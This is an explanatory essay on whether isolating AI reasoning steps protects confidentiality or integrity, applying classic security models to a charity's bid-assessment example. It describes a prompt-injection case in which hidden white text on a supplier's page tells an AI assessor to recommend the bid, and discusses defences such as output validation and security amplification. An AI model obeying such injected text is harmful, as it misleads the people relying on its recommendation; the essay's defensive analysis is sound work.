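# Integrity versus confidentiality as the aim of isolating reasoning steps

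## What is an isolated reasoning step, and what could isolating it protect?

In an isolated reasoning step, a person or an AI model receives a limited text and returns an answer without seeing anything else of the task. Several proposals for making AI systems more capable, or easier to supervise, combine many such steps, so that each handles a small piece of a hard question and others build on its answer. Isolation can serve confidentiality and integrity, two aims that computer security has long distinguished. Confidentiality means keeping information from those not entitled to it. Integrity means preventing anything from improperly altering or influencing trusted data and conclusions. A design can achieve one of these aims and fail completely at the other, and the literature on isolated reasoning seldom uses either term.

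### Splitting a question

In a reasoning tree, a first worker splits a question into subquestions, which other workers may split again, and the answers pass back up. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organisation Ought, gives a multiplication as an example. A worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?", asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. The worker then asks for the sum of these and one more 5,019, receives 1,761,669, and returns it. Each subquestion goes to a different worker, who could have split it further. The question at the top is the root of the tree, and the questions that nobody splits are its leaves.

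Bounded context is the rule that a step sees only the text passed to it. For example, the worker who multiplies 50 by 5,019 does not know that the larger problem is 351 × 5,019. Large documents can still enter the tree of steps, because a question may contain a pointer, a reference that a step can open one piece at a time or pass on unopened. But the rule has drawbacks. Ought points out that a mistake at the root spoils the whole answer, that a mistake lower down can spread if the steps above it are done carelessly, and that more calls mean more chances of failure. If 100 steps each fail independently one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. The overall process can also go wrong even when every worker acts sensibly on what they see, because nobody sees all of it.

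Amplification means making a stronger question-answerer by letting an overseer, the person or model in charge of a question, delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to trained assistants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates one step of amplification with a person who has 15 minutes at a computer and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answers arrive at once. If every copy has 100 copies in turn, the second layer alone holds 10,000 workers, so nobody could run a deep tree with real people. Beth Barnes, who had worked on these methods at OpenAI, described a solution in an interview with Daniel Filan. Developers train a model to imitate a person doing the small tasks, then train a second model to imitate that person working with the first model's help, and so on. Each round substitutes for a deeper tree, so nobody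 has to build one.

Debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum version in which both systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human then picks the winner. In their example about choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February, because the debate follows only one path through an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. Strong opponents have every reason to choose that path well. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues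 call an empirical matter for any given setting. They tested a toy version with an image classifier as the judge, which could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Barnes cautioned that a win in a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms it should have.

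Amplification isolates every worker in the tree by giving each a narrow view, whereas in a debate the judge has the narrow view and the two debaters may know everything about the question.

Both differ from the way a language model ordinarily reasons, which is to write out its working as one long text, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, described the process as predicting the most likely next token "from the text so far". Anything already in the text, such as a mistaken assumption, a confidential figure or a sentence copied from a stranger's website, can therefore influence everything that comes after it. One advantage of a chain of thought is that a reasoner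 with all the material in view can notice that two documents contradict each other, which two isolated workers with one document each cannot. But a chain of thought has no point at which the information passed on is restricted. A tree can restrict it in the questions passed down and the answers passed up, but only to the extent that someone limits what these can contain, so a leaf that returns a whole web page word for word provides no isolation.

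### Why researchers wanted small steps

The first motive for isolating reasoning steps was mostly curiosity about capability. Ought gave the name factored cognition to breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, and wanted to learn whether such contributions from people "who don't know the big picture" could add up to solutions to difficult problems. In one experiment, programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Another line of work, which Ought reported in January 2020, examined whether people could evaluate structured arguments about movie reviews in pieces.

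Safety was another early reason. Ought's stated mission was to find scalable ways of using machine learning for deliberation, which requires records of how people deliberate, and small explicit steps provide such records. A model can learn to imitate the steps, and developers can then apply the learned behaviour repeatedly. That is a central part of iterated distillation and amplification, the researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $525,000 for Ought in May 2018, it said Ought wanted to "leverage machine learning to help people think" and called amplification relevant to alignment. By September 2022, supervision had become the main argument. Ought's tutorial from that month, also titled *Factored Cognition*, presents splitting tasks as a prerequisite for making a language model's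 reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise the steps as well as the final result.

None of these reasons concerns keeping secrets, but one passage in Ought's taxonomy comes close to a security argument. It describes meta-execution, in which workers reason about data that stays hidden behind pointers. Ought suggests that if seeing all the data at once would make a worker malfunction, the system may be able to avoid this by analysing the data in pieces. This is a concern about what a text might do to its reader, which in security terms is a concern about integrity. That classification is an inference, since the taxonomy does not use the term.

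### What may a step learn, and what may its answer change?

Confidentiality concerns what information a reasoning step may access, and integrity concerns what the step's answer may change.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both aims in its glossary entry for *information security*. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. The entry also includes availability, meaning timely and reliable access, but isolation does little to protect that. Another definition that NIST lists suits reasoning steps particularly well because it bars information from reaching unauthorised "individuals, entities, or processes", and a call to a language model is a process. Even a step that isn't seeking a secret can put what it has learned into its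 answer or into a message to the outside world, so keeping the secret from that step prevents the step from repeating it.

The important word in the definition of integrity is "improper", because answers in a reasoning tree are supposed to change the conclusion. For example, an audited figure may properly lead the root to reject a purchase. Integrity fails when something influences the conclusion that shouldn't, or influences it more than it should. Deciding which influences are improper is much harder than deciding what is secret.

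### A charity considers a bid

Suppose a charity asks an AI system whether to accept a supplier's bid. The system splits the question among four steps, a root and three leaves beneath it. The root gives the final recommendation and has access to a secret, the highest price the charity is willing to pay, say £50,000. One leaf reads the supplier's public web page, another reads audited accounts that the charity received in confidence, and the third reads private complaints about the supplier that nobody knows to be true or false.

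Suppose the root needs price information, so it sends the first leaf the subquestion "Can this supplier do the work for less than our limit of £50,000?" The leaf types the question into the search box on the supplier's site, where the server records every query. The supplier then withdraws its offer of £44,000 and makes a new one of £49,500. Confidentiality failed because the query revealed the limit. Integrity held because no step relied on false information, and "accept" may even have been the right recommendation on the evidence.

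Now suppose the root had been more careful and asked only, "What does the supplier's web page say about its prices and experience?" The secret stays at the root. But the page contains a line, in white text on a white background, instructing any AI system that assesses the supplier to report that it meets every requirement and to recommend its bid. The leaf includes the recommendation in its answer. The root treats it as the leaf's own assessment and advises the charity to accept, so the supplier gets the contract even though it learned nothing about the charity.

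The second failure is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but language models have no such separation, according to the NCSC's *prompt injection is not sql injection*, a post of December 2025. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train a model to prioritize its real instructions, or mark which part of its input is data. The NCSC does not dismiss these methods, but it observes that each adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none internally. It also thinks the attack may prove worse than SQL injection and harder to counteract, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC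 warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported. It recommends thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", which has powers that an outsider can trick it into using on the outsider's behalf. In the charity's case, that power is the root's recommendation, which the white text reached through a leaf that had no power to accept anything.

A web page can also mislead without containing instructions. If the supplier falsely claims twenty years of experience, the leaf may report the claim accurately and the root may accept it as true. This ordinary deception also threatens integrity, and even a model fully immune to prompt injection could be deceived by it.

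The two failures need different remedies. Keeping the £50,000 from the web-reading leaf prevents the leak but does nothing about the white text, because the leaf needs no secrets to pass on a bad recommendation. To address the white text, the charity could require the leaf to return only a number, the price listed on the page. A sentence urging acceptance could then not reach the root, although the supplier could still post a false price. This restriction would not prevent the leak, because the secret goes down to the leaf and out of the system before the leaf returns anything. Both remedies rely on bounded context, which keeps the root's secret from the leaf in the first case and the supplier's words from the root in the second.

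The complaints are harder to handle than the price or the web page. They are private, so the charity should limit who reads them, but they are also unverified and perhaps malicious, so it should limit which decisions they can affect. The audited accounts are equally private but far more reliable. A single scale from "handle freely" to "handle with care" would group the complaints with the accounts, even though the root should rely on the accounts and treat the complaints with caution. Secrecy and trust therefore need separate scales, and the Bell–LaPadula, Biba and Clark–Wilson security models give different rules for them.

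## What do the Bell–LaPadula, Biba and Clark–Wilson models require?

Bell–LaPadula is a secrecy model from American military computing in the early 1970s, when one machine might hold files that only some of its users were cleared to read. The Biba model applies the same kind of rule, based on levels, to integrity, while the Clark–Wilson model relies on certified procedures instead. None of the three was designed for reasoning steps, so every application of them to the charity's reasoning tree below is an inference.

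### Bell–LaPadula: information may only move up

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described a computer system mathematically and gave precise meanings to "security" and "compromise". Their model distinguishes objects, such as files, from subjects, which are running programs that read and write objects on a user's behalf. Every subject and object carries a label, a mark that here records its secrecy level, written λ (lambda). The usual military levels are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Later writers produced so many variants that the exact meaning of the model became unclear, as Sandhu remarked in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, a survey of 1993. He worked with a minimal version, which has two central rules for a subject s and an object o:

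- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

A program running at the secret level can therefore read an unclassified timetable but cannot write to it, and an unclassified program cannot read a secret plan. Reading moves information from the object to the subject, and writing does the reverse, so the two rules together let information move only to places at least as secret as its source.

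The read rule is easy to justify. Sandhu explains the write rule with an example. Tom has a private file that he wants Dick to read and Harry not to read, so he gives permission only to Dick. Dick edits files with a text editor that Harry wrote, which secretly copies Tom's file into a new one and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Dick has done nothing wrong and the system has enforced every permission as set, but Harry can now read what was in Tom's file. If Tom and Dick work at the secret level and Harry has only an unclassified account, the write rule prevents this. Dick's editor runs as a secret program and can write only to files labelled secret or above, so Harry's programs cannot open the copy. If Harry also had a secret account, the two rules would not stop him.

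Bell–LaPadula's write rule restricts programs rather than people. Someone with secret clearance may write an unclassified letter after logging in at the unclassified level, because the model assumes that people will keep secrets but that programs may contain hidden instructions. A reasoning step is like a program in this respect, even when a capable AI model carries it out, because text it reads may have changed its goal.

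In the charity's case, the root holds the £50,000 limit and would run at a secret level, while the leaf that browses the web would run at a public one. The write rule bars the root from sending that leaf anything, even the harmless question about the supplier's prices, because permission depends only on the labels. A public-level step that had never received the limit could still write the question, so the charity would have to decide what to ask the web before introducing the limit.

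Bell–LaPadula has gaps even as a model of secrecy. A secret program can signal to an unclassified one by taking up and releasing large amounts of memory in a coded pattern, which the unclassified program detects by checking how much memory is free. Such an indirect route is called a covert channel, and Sandhu puts the possible rate as high as several million bits per second if nobody tries to reduce it. Labels are another weak point. McLean (1987) discussed an imaginary System Z, which lowers every label to the bottom level and then grants every request. Defenders of the model replied that it implicitly forbids changes to labels. McLean answered that the model as originally presented contains no such principle, and that one of its inventors' own rules for a real operating system violates it.

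The standard Bell–LaPadula write rule allows an unclassified program to write to a secret file, and so to damage or destroy its contents. The rule permits this because no secret information leaks. Some versions of the model prevent such writes by letting programs write only at their own level.

### Biba: the same rules turned over

Kenneth Biba developed his model in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by the research organisation MITRE for the US Air Force. Its leading example is a database of transport routes between American states. Many unimportant programs use the database, but in a national emergency the military's logistics programs depend on it being correct. Everybody should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it. No secrecy level achieves this, because a low level lets programs at the lowest level write to the database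 and a high level stops them from reading it.

Biba therefore gave subjects and objects a separate integrity level, written here as ω (omega), which records how far one can trust them. His strict integrity policy has these rules:

- s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- s may write o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Under the Biba model, a trusted logistics program may read the trusted route database but not a route list that a stranger uploaded. The stranger's program may read the database but cannot alter it. Biba reverses the level comparisons in Bell–LaPadula's read and write rules, so information can move only towards equal or lower trust.

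The read rule makes the policy strict. A trusted program that reads bad data or runs a tampered subroutine can do damage that the write rule would never catch, because the program is allowed to write. MITRE's report proves that the two rules together prevent information from flowing to a more trusted object, however many steps it passes through. Suppose information passes from object o₁ to object o₂ through subject s₁, then to o₃ through s₂, and so on. Each subject has read one object and written the next, so ω(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ ω(sᵢ) ≤ ω(oᵢ). Chaining the inequalities gives ω(oₙ₊₁) ≤ ω(o₁), so the last object can be no more trusted than the first. In a reasoning tree, therefore, passing a web page through ten successive summaries does not make its contents any more trustworthy.

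The report also restricts how programs call one another. A subject may invoke another only if the other's integrity level is equal or lower. Biba treated an ordinary subroutine call as two invocations, one to start the work and one to return to the caller, so each side needs permission to invoke the other. Under strict integrity, both can have it only if their levels are equal. In the charity's case, a trusted root may send a question to an untrusted leaf, but the leaf may not send an answer back, so neither the supplier's white text nor the price can reach the recommendation.

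Biba's low-water-mark policy is gentler. A subject may read anything, but after reading object o its own level becomes

ω′(s) = min(ω(s), ω(o)).

The write rule stays the same. A top-level program that reads a middle-level file drops to the middle level and can no longer change top-level files. If the charity's root read the supplier's web page, it could still reason about the page but could no longer write a trusted recommendation. It could, however, write one before reading the page.

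MITRE's report describes this policy as having "rather disagreeable behavior". A program's level can only fall, so a program may lock itself out of files it needs to finish its work, and the only way to recover is to restart it. This is less of a problem for reasoning steps, which are short-lived. A new call to a model begins with an empty context and could begin at a fresh level too, so a tree can have one step read untrusted text and then discard that step. Some language-model agents now use labels that work in much the same way.

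The report also describes less strict versions. In one, an object's level falls when a less trusted subject writes to it. This reveals the damage but doesn't prevent it. Another only keeps a running record of how far each file may have been corrupted. Under the ring policy, a subject may read anything without losing its level, and the programmer is responsible for checking what the program reads. Biba recommended the strict policy for most purposes and the ring policy where the strict one proved too cumbersome. According to Young's university lecture slides, *Modeling Integrity*, only the strict version had much lasting influence, and it is what people usually mean by "the Biba model".

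### Why one label cannot serve both aims

If a single label ℓ marks both secrecy and trust, with "high" meaning secret and trusted, then enforcing Bell–LaPadula and Biba together lets a step exchange information only with steps and files at its own level. Bell–LaPadula allows a step s to read a file o only if ℓ(s) ≥ ℓ(o), and Biba allows it only if ℓ(s) ≤ ℓ(o). Both conditions hold only when ℓ(s) = ℓ(o), and the two write rules give the same result.

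If secrecy and trust rise together on a single label, Bell–LaPadula and Biba conflict, and enforcing both blocks nearly every flow. Sandhu points out that "up" and "down" are only conventions, and that a system built to enforce one model can enforce the other if its scale is reversed. So the designer could let "high" mean secret and untrusted, and "low" mean public and trusted. Both models would then permit the same flows, from low to high. But this label could not describe the charity's audited accounts, which are secret and trusted, or the supplier's web page, which is public and untrusted.

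The remedy is to give everything two independent labels and to require both models' permission for each access:

- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o) and ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o) and ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

With two levels of each kind, there are four combinations, all of which occur in the charity's case.

| Label | Example | Steps that may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | The charity's published purchasing rules | All steps |
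| Secret, trusted | The audited accounts and the £50,000 limit | Secret steps, trusted or untrusted |
| Public, untrusted | The supplier's web page | Untrusted steps, public or secret |
| Secret, untrusted | The private complaints | Secret, untrusted steps only |

Public, trusted information may flow anywhere, and any information may flow to places labelled secret and untrusted. Secrecy forbids information from flowing from the accounts to the web page, and integrity forbids the reverse. When a step combines texts with different labels, the result takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them, so a summary of the accounts and the complaints is secret and untrusted. A step with that label can read everything in the tree but can write only to places with the same label.

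Sandhu reports that several operating systems, databases and network products for the military have implemented the combination, and he describes a design by Lipner for ordinary commercial data processing. Lipner's levels and categories allow 192 labels, of which the design uses nine. System programs have the highest integrity. The audit trail has the highest secrecy, so every program may add to it but only system managers may read it.

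Even with two labels, the charity's tree does not work. Its root must know a secret and produce a trusted recommendation, so it has to be secret and trusted, and the table shows that such a step may not read the web page or the complaints. Lowering the root's trust would let it read them, but its recommendation would then be untrusted. No assignment of labels lets a trusted recommendation depend on the supplier's price, so someone has to make an exception. The exception for integrity is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat less trusted data as more trusted, and the exception for secrecy is declassification, a deliberate decision to release something secret. Lipner also needed an exception, and let system-control programs write down. Sandhu gives the general case of a sanitizing process that may receive secret information and write to the public, although no direct flow from secret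 to public is allowed. He notes that designers usually treat such arrangements as exceptions outside the framework of levels, so the models do not cover the most delicate operation in the system.

### Noninterference

Rules about reading and writing cover only the routes a designer has thought of as reading or writing. Noninterference instead sets a condition on results. SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, defines it for security domains, the parts of a system that the policy treats as units. One domain is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what is later visible to the second.

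For a single reasoning step, the condition is easy to write down. Let f(p, x) be the step's public output when it receives public input p and secret input x. The step satisfies the secrecy form of noninterference if

f(p, x) = f(p, x′) for every p and every pair of secrets x and x′.

If changing the secret doesn't change what the public can see, the public output carries no information about the secret. The charity's first mishap violates this condition, because the query in the supplier's search box would have been different if the limit had been £60,000. Programs that signal through memory also violate it if "output" includes the amount of free memory.

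For integrity, let g(t, u) be the trusted output when the step receives trusted input t and untrusted input u. The requirement becomes

g(t, u) = g(t, u′) for every t and every pair of untrusted inputs u and u′.

Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, put this as the independence of trusted output from untrusted input. If the charity's recommendation met the condition, the supplier could put anything at all on its web page, including white text and false prices, and the recommendation would stay the same. (A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so for such a step the comparison would be between the probabilities of each answer.)

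The integrity form is too strong for the charity, which has a good reason to let the supplier's price affect the decision. It is also too weak, because a step that ignores all its inputs and always recommends "accept" satisfies it, as does one that reads only the audited accounts and adds them up wrongly. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, reach a similar judgement about information-flow approaches to integrity. They find noninterference appealing because it gives end-to-end assurance, which access controls do not, but they consider the resulting notion of integrity weaker than practice needs. Secrecy does not have this problem, because a step that always says "accept" keeps every secret, which is all that secrecy requires.

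### Clark–Wilson: valid data and certified procedures

Businesses have long protected their accounts against fraud and mistakes without using military clearances. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, based a model of integrity on those practices. They argued that a lattice, the mathematical structure that security levels form, is not enough to describe integrity policies, and that protecting integrity and controlling disclosure need separate mechanisms.

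The Clark–Wilson model has four kinds of component. A constrained data item is one whose integrity the organisation wants to protect, such as the charity's payments ledger. An unconstrained data item is anything else that may enter the system, such as a typed figure or a web page. A transformation procedure is a program, such as one that pays an invoice, that may change constrained items and must take them from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained items are valid when it runs. For the ledger, it might check that debits equal credits and that every payment has an approved invoice.

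Nine rules connect these components. People certify the five rules marked C, and the computer system enforces the four marked E.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Every verification procedure must correctly establish that the constrained items are valid when it runs. |
| C2 | Every transformation procedure must leave constrained items valid if they were valid before. The certifier lists the items on which each procedure may work. |
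| C3 | The permissions listed under E2 must keep incompatible duties apart. |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must record enough in an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
| C5 | A transformation procedure that takes an unconstrained item must, for every possible value of it, make a valid change or no change. |
| E1 | Only transformation procedures may change constrained items, and each may change only the items listed for it. |
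| E2 | The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which items, and refuses everything else. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. |
| E4 | Only the certifier may change the lists, and a certifier may not run the procedures that he or she certifies. |

The core of the scheme is an argument by induction. A verification procedure establishes that the ledger is valid today (C1). Only transformation procedures can change the ledger (E1), and each one turns a valid ledger into another valid ledger (C2), so the ledger remains valid after any number of changes. The remaining rules cover who may make the changes, how others can check them later, and what happens when information arrives from outside.

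Most of the difficulty is in certifying the procedures. The computer can block a procedure that is not on the list, but a person must first judge that the listed procedures are correct. Clark–Wilson explicitly requires this judgement, while Biba's model assumes that someone outside the system has established that a program behaves properly before the integrity policy begins to protect it.

Integrity can also fail through interactions between programs that may each look harmless when inspected alone. *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, by Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, describes a largely automated system for checking Clark–Wilson integrity across whole sets of processes. They built it because a badly configured computer can easily contain a dependence that nobody intended. In their example, an untrusted user's program may be able to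 change the settings of sshd, the service that controls remote logins, through a script that the machine runs on a schedule.

### Rule C5: every possible value

Biba's strict policy keeps untrusted data away from trusted programs. Clark–Wilson's rule C5 lets it in, provided that a certified procedure either turns the unconstrained item into a valid constrained one or rejects it, for any value the item could have.

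Suppose the charity has a procedure that records a supplier's price, using text from the leaf that read the web page. If the text consists only of digits and represents a number from 1 to 1,000,000, the procedure stores that number as a quotation. Otherwise it stores nothing. For example, "44000" passes this check, while the word "accept", an empty message and the text of a whole book all fail. A certifier can satisfy rule C5 here without testing every possible text, because every text either passes or fails, and the record is valid afterwards in both cases.

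Now suppose that a programmer writes the procedure differently and pastes the text straight into a database command. The procedure works for every price that an honest supplier has ever sent, but it allows SQL injection. Ordinary tests might never reveal this, because the dangerous inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Under rule C5, the procedure fails certification if it mishandles even one value, however rare. That is the right standard when an opponent chooses the input, because the opponent will look for that value.

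If a language model that reads the supplier's page and writes a recommendation were a transformation procedure, it would have to meet the same standard. Someone would have to prove that no page could make it recommend a bid improperly, and passing tests on a million pages would not prove this. Such a proof looks infeasible for the model alone because, as the NCSC observed, language models do not keep instructions and data apart.

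The charity can still satisfy the rule by certifying a check on the model's output instead of the model itself. If the leaf's answer has to pass through the procedure that accepts only digits, the stored record will be a valid price no matter what the page did to the model. The certifier then only has to understand a few lines of ordinary code. A debate judge is harder to protect this way because it must read free text from two debaters, at least one of whom is arguing for a wrong answer.

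A record can be valid but false. A supplier that posts a false price of £44,000 produces a valid record, and rule C5 lets it choose any number in the permitted range. The protection the rule gives therefore depends on how the organisation defines validity. If the charity counted any recommendation of "accept" or "reject" as valid, whatever the evidence, a procedure that gave whichever recommendation the supplier wanted would comply.

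To state the contrast with noninterference exactly, let T(d, u) be the state of the constrained data after a procedure has worked on valid data d and untrusted input u, and let V be the set of valid states. Noninterference requires T(d, u) = T(d, u′) for all u and u′, so the untrusted input must not affect the resulting state. Rule C5 requires that T(d, u) belong to V for all u, so the input may affect the resulting state as long as that state is valid. Birgisson and colleagues make the same distinction between integrity as independence from untrusted input and integrity as the preservation of an invariant, a condition that must stay true throughout. Neither property implies the other. The price recorder preserves validity but lets the supplier influence the record, while a procedure that always adds the same unapproved payment is unaffected by untrusted input but leaves the ledger invalid.

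### Separation of duty

A procedure can keep the ledger in order while someone uses it to pay for goods that never arrived, because the computer cannot check deliveries. Businesses guard against this with separation of duty, which requires different people to carry out different parts of an operation, so that a fraud needs at least two dishonest people. Rule C3 brings this practice into the model, and rule E2 enforces it.

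Nash and Poland's 1990 conference paper, *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, uses invoice handling as its example. Someone enters the invoice, someone verifies that the goods came and the price is right, and someone authorises payment. A simple scheme gives these tasks to clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors. Real offices are more flexible. An officer with nothing else to do will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself. Nash and Poland therefore propose that a user may perform a task on an item if the user has authority for that type of task and has performed no other task on that item.

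Separation of duties is static when tasks are assigned to fixed roles, and dynamic when a person's permission depends on what has already happened to a particular invoice. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) complains that proposals based on Biba's labels often missed the dynamic kind. He also complains that papers built on static separation, including the original Clark–Wilson paper, ignored the common case in which a supervisor stands in for an absent clerk. A supervisor who prepares a payment voucher must not then approve it. Sandhu was surprised that Clark and Wilson later considered dynamic separation very difficult to achieve. He proposes keeping a short history inside each voucher, like the signatures on a paper form, so that the system can bar anyone already named there from performing another step.

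Nash and Poland also show that the nine rules forbid some practices that work. Banks used a hand-held device, the RGL250, to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in the instruction, and the device produced an authentication code only after two officers from different teams had approved it. The officers had to log on with passwords, but the clerk never logged on, which violates rule E3. Several thousand of the devices were in use, and auditors accepted them as giving high assurance. The arrangement makes sense because an anonymous and unreliable worker need not endanger the result if someone above, in this case the officers, can check the work and has a duty to do so.

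Separation of duties is harder to define when programs make the decisions. Sandhu argued that preparing, approving and paying a voucher should be done by three programs, and that no single programmer should be able to modify all three. Some other writers thought one program was enough, as long as its programmer did not also operate it. Sandhu's reasoning also applies to a tree in which every step is a call to the same language model. Dividing the work among three calls limits the text each one receives, but it does not provide three independent judgements. The calls share the same training and its flaws, so a text that misleads one may mislead the others.

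### Can a lattice of labels capture integrity?

Others soon disputed Clark and Wilson's claim that a lattice is not enough. Theodore Lee argued in 1988 that integrity labels, together with some partially trusted programs, could enforce the kind of policy they described. Each type of task would carry a label listing the roles allowed to perform it. Nash and Poland tested this on their invoices. To let officers help with the backlog, the certifier must list "officer" for both entering and verifying. Nothing in the labels then prevents one officer from doing both to the same invoice. Shockley achieved dynamic separation of duties by adding a check before each transaction. Nash and Poland reply that an auditor would regard this check as the main control, and that Shockley had therefore added the kind of separate mechanism whose necessity was in dispute.

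Labels can depend on history, as Biba's low-water-mark labels do, but they are poorly suited to separation of duty, which restricts what one person may do with one invoice. An officer who entered invoice 17 must not verify it but should remain free to verify invoice 18, even though a general label would be the same for both. A designer could create a new category for each invoice, but the number of categories would grow with the business, and some other mechanism would still have to assign them. Clark and Wilson were therefore right about separation of duty for practical purposes, although enforcing it with labels is not mathematically impossible.

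Clark and Wilson's case is stronger still on correctness. Biba's rules track where data came from, so if a trusted program reads trusted accounts and adds them up wrongly, the total still counts as trusted. Clark–Wilson also requires the processing to be correct, and rule C2 requires every procedure to be certified. Biba recognised this gap in his MITRE report. He distinguished external threats, in which one part of a system corrupts another, from internal ones, in which a part is itself malicious or, more probably, incorrect. He left internal threats to program verification and conceded that a mandatory policy like his has little effect on accidental errors. The two models therefore disagree less than the dispute suggests. A lattice can express one component of integrity, the restriction of untrusted influence, and Biba had claimed little more for it.

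Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, defined a separate measure for each of the two components. Contamination is the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. It is the dual of a leak of secrets, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public". Suppression is the amount of information missing from outputs. One form, program suppression, is the amount of information about the correct output that a program loses through an attacker's influence or implementation errors. Another, channel suppression, is the amount of information that a noisy channel loses in transmission. In the conference paper, they held that suppression has no counterpart in confidentiality. In the journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), they claimed only that it has no interesting counterpart.

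A reasoning step can have suppression without contamination, or contamination without suppression. Suppose the correct recommendation on a bid is "accept" half the time and "reject" half the time, so that knowing it provides one bit of information. A step that always answers "accept" has no contamination, because nothing the supplier writes can change the answer, but its suppression is a full bit, because the answer carries no information about which recommendation is correct. A step that nobody has attacked but that gives the wrong answer at random 11 percent of the time also has no contamination, and its suppression is about half a bit. A leaf that passes on one of 1,024 possible prices from the supplier's page can have up to 10 bits of contamination, yet it has no suppression if the price is true and the decision depends on it. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh extended an existing software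 tool to calculate both measures for programs in a small programming language.

Narrowing what a leaf may return limits contamination but can increase suppression. A "yes" or "no" answer can carry at most one bit from the supplier to the root, but the root may need a qualification, or a warning that two documents conflict, which a one-word answer can't include. The one-bit limit also offers little protection when the whole decision is a single bit, as when the charity must accept or reject, because a supplier who controls that bit controls the outcome.

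## What was bounded context in amplification meant to prevent?

Paul Christiano wanted the workers in an amplification tree to read very little because he feared attacks through the text they read. He used "attack" to mean a series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating with the person who asked the question. A worker might sabotage the others because of a clever argument, a threat, or a flaw in the software that displays the question. A model trained to imitate a person will tend to fail on the same inputs as that person, and a system that searches hard for whatever earns a person's approval is likely to find inputs that earn it for bad reasons.

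### Making bad inputs harder to find

If workers fail only at random, a vote among them helps. Suppose three workers answer the same question, and each fails independently one time in a hundred. The majority then goes wrong about three times in ten thousand. But a vote does not help against the white text in the charity's case, which may mislead all three. Christiano's term for reducing random failures is reliability amplification. In October 2016 he proposed a separate remedy for bad inputs, security amplification, which means making it harder to find an input on which a policy behaves badly. (A policy is a way of responding to inputs, such as a person's or a trained model's.)

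The procedure starts with a policy A that answers in, say, a second, and calls it many times over a day to build a more secure policy A⁺. Developers then train a fast model to imitate A⁺ and repeat the procedure with that model. Christiano wanted each round to multiply the attacker's work. Twenty rounds would make an attack about a million times harder to find if each round doubled the work, but only 21 times harder if each round added the original amount.

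The builders must manage this without learning which inputs are bad, because the attacker may be smarter than they are. Christiano also said that the method removes weaknesses that came from the human, but not those that the training process introduces. He added that it cannot protect overseers from the model they are training, and that it needs a starting policy that random inputs rarely break, a condition he thought careful humans meet.

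### Meta-execution

Christiano's proposed method was meta-execution, the scheme mentioned in Ought's taxonomy in which data stays hidden behind pointers. A message is text plus pointers to other messages or to workers. The charity's root might see only "Should we accept [bid], given [web page]?", where the brackets stand for pointers. It can open a pointer, start a new worker, send a worker a message and read the reply, or finish by replying. Each pointer it opens and each question it asks uses up part of a fixed budget. At the end, software converts the tree's answer into an action through questions as small as "Is the number even or odd?"

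Some worker still has to look at each piece of the page. What every other worker sees depends on the original input, which an attacker may control, and on how other workers chose to represent it. Those workers try not to create anything dangerous to read, and Christiano hoped that an attacker would have to work harder to overcome their caution.

He illustrated this with the example of a magic phrase. Suppose a worker fails completely on seeing the words "not playing solitaire", and nobody, including the worker, knows this. In meta-execution, a sentence containing the phrase arrives as something like "the string with characters [x]". Workers group the characters into words, and a different worker answers questions about each word. Others build up the meaning, for example that [x] has property [y], where [y] points to "does not have property [z]" and [z] points to an activity. Together, the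 workers can then reason about someone who is not playing solitaire, even though none of them has read the phrase.

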